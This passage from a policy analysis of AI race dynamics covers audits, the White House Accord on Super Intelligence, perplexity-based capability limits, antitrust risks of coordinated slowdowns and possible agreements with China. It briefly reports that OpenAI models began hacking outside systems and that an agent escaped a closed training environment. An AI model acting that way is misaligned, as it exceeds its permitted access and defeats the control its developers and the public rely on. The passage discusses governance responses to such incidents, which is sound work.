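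Audits are similarly limited. An auditor can test published weights without permission, but can't see how the developer trained them, what its staff knew about the dangers or which tests it skipped. An auditor of a closed American developer can ask for all of this information, but the developer usually pays the auditor and can replace it the next year. Illinois will be the first state to require such audits. Unless its law covers Chinese developers, the companies that publish the least about their safety work will again be exempt.

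### The White House Accord

American developers have also made a joint promise. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies (OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
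2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". It may still have a little legal force, because a listed company could be sued for falsely telling investors that it had these controls. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, a board committee that received those warnings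 directly might have made a difference.

The Accord does not address speed, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. It also leaves the pressure from cheap models unchanged, because no Chinese developer signed it. But it would make cuts to safety work easier to detect, because outsiders and directors would see what the developer had dropped.

### Limits on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a limit on AI capability in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). Under their plan, developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. The thresholds could rise as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the plan does not say where the first limit should be,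 who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. OpenAI says it halted work on its strongest models "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped from a closed training environment in September. It argues that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind.

The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower score means better prediction. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/10, its perplexity is 10. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is one divided by their geometric mean. For example, probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 have a geometric mean of 1/4, so the perplexity is 4.

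Anyone can measure perplexity on an open-weight model without the developer's help, which is an advantage when dealing with outside developers of cheap models. The test text would have to stay secret, or developers could train on it. A bigger problem is that training a model to carry out tasks can make it far more capable without improving its predictions. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made a similar objection on 4 December, arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error.

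A limit that binds only American developers would soon lose its effect. If their Chinese followers are six months behind when the Americans stop at the limit, the followers will catch up in six months, and the Americans must then either fall behind or break the agreement. If the followers rely on copying the leaders and move at half speed without them, the limit can last a year. Chip controls could extend it further. Such a limit gives time for safety research and negotiation, but it can't replace an agreement that includes China.

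State support matters here in a way it doesn't for ordinary price competition, because a government that wanted the lead for its own reasons could pay a developer to go past the limit even if nobody expected a profit. A private follower might be content to stay just behind the leaders, where models are cheaper to develop.

### The antitrust problem

Competition law makes it risky for developers to agree to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging developers to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies. They argue that an agreement to progress more slowly than the companies would under competition reduces the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google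 violated antitrust laws* (2026).

According to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. But their complaint cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If those employees are right, a win for the plaintiffs would leave companies only the kind of slowdown they are least willing to attempt. American antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so if 50 million subscribers each lost $1 a month in value for a year, the companies would owe $1.8 billion.

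In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society feared that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court held that an association cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because cheap rivals were forcing them to cut corners would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

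Amodei wants the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman says companies needn't wait for an exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the industry's request for a broad exemption as an attempt to protect its own position, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust protection, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

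Developers can probably cooperate on safety a good deal without an antitrust exemption. Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an exemption but welcomed official guidance. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing routes allow more coordination than the debate suggests. Sharing test methods or accident reports should be fairly safe legally. Agreeing on release dates is much riskier, and agreeing on prices is plainly illegal.

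If customers can easily switch to cheap Chinese models such as DeepSeek, American developers who make an agreement gain less power to exploit customers, which helps their antitrust defence. But the same switching makes the agreement less useful for safety. A law that set the pace of development for everyone would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because companies can legally obey such a law and lobby for it.

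### Agreements that include China

American politicians often cite China as the reason not to slow down. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. The experts Qi interviewed see the calls for a slowdown as another attempt to contain China. Amodei's proposal partly supports this view, since he also wants to preserve the American lead. A Chinese developer has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it permanently behind its American competitors.

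The US and Chinese governments have agreed on very little about AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much by agreeing to this, whereas a limit on training would be a large sacrifice and hard to check. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that they were moving further apart even as the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July.

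Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The prime minister's office announced on 30 November that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. China belongs to the G20, so the compact, unlike the White House Accord, could include the government that regulates DeepSeek and Moonshot. A group that large usually agrees only on general principles, and Britain has not proposed penalties.

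China may be more likely to accept a narrower request. It already makes developers test public chatbots before launch, mostly for political content. It could add tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and require developers to run them before publishing model weights. This would protect Chinese banks and hospitals as well as foreign ones, without requiring any Chinese developer to stay behind its competitors. The United States could offer to apply the same rule to its own open-weight models.

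### Comparing the measures

The measures in this section act on later links in the chain from cheap models to greater danger: the third (rivals lose revenue or their lead), the fourth (rivals race or cut safety work) or the fifth (total risk rises). None of them removes the first two links, which are below-cost prices and state money.

| Measure | Link | Main side effect | Evidence that it works |
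|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for powerful models | 4 and 5 | Efficient models may fall below the threshold | Wide legal reach, but enforcement has barely begun |
| American state laws | 4 | Slightly higher costs for American developers than for most Chinese ones | Little so far |
| Grants for independent safety research | 4 and 5 | Developers may use the results to go faster | Good in theory, unmeasured in practice |
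| Public testing | 5 | May point attackers to the most capable models | Strong on finding weak safeguards, little on whether users respond |
| Subsidized American open-weight models | 3 and 5 | Can draw users from safer closed models or add a racer | Weak, with mixed results in theory |
| Liability for developers and hosts | 4 and 5 | Some users may move to unfiltered copies | Good in theory, weak for poor or foreign developers |
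| Independent audits | 4 | Developers may choose lenient auditors | Little so far |
| White House Accord | 4 | Politicians may treat it as a substitute for law | Weak, since it has no penalties |
| Capability limits among American developers | 4 and 5 | Antitrust risk, and outsiders catch up | Theoretical models only |
| Agreement with China on testing open weights | 5 | Slower releases, and disputes over compliance | Untried |
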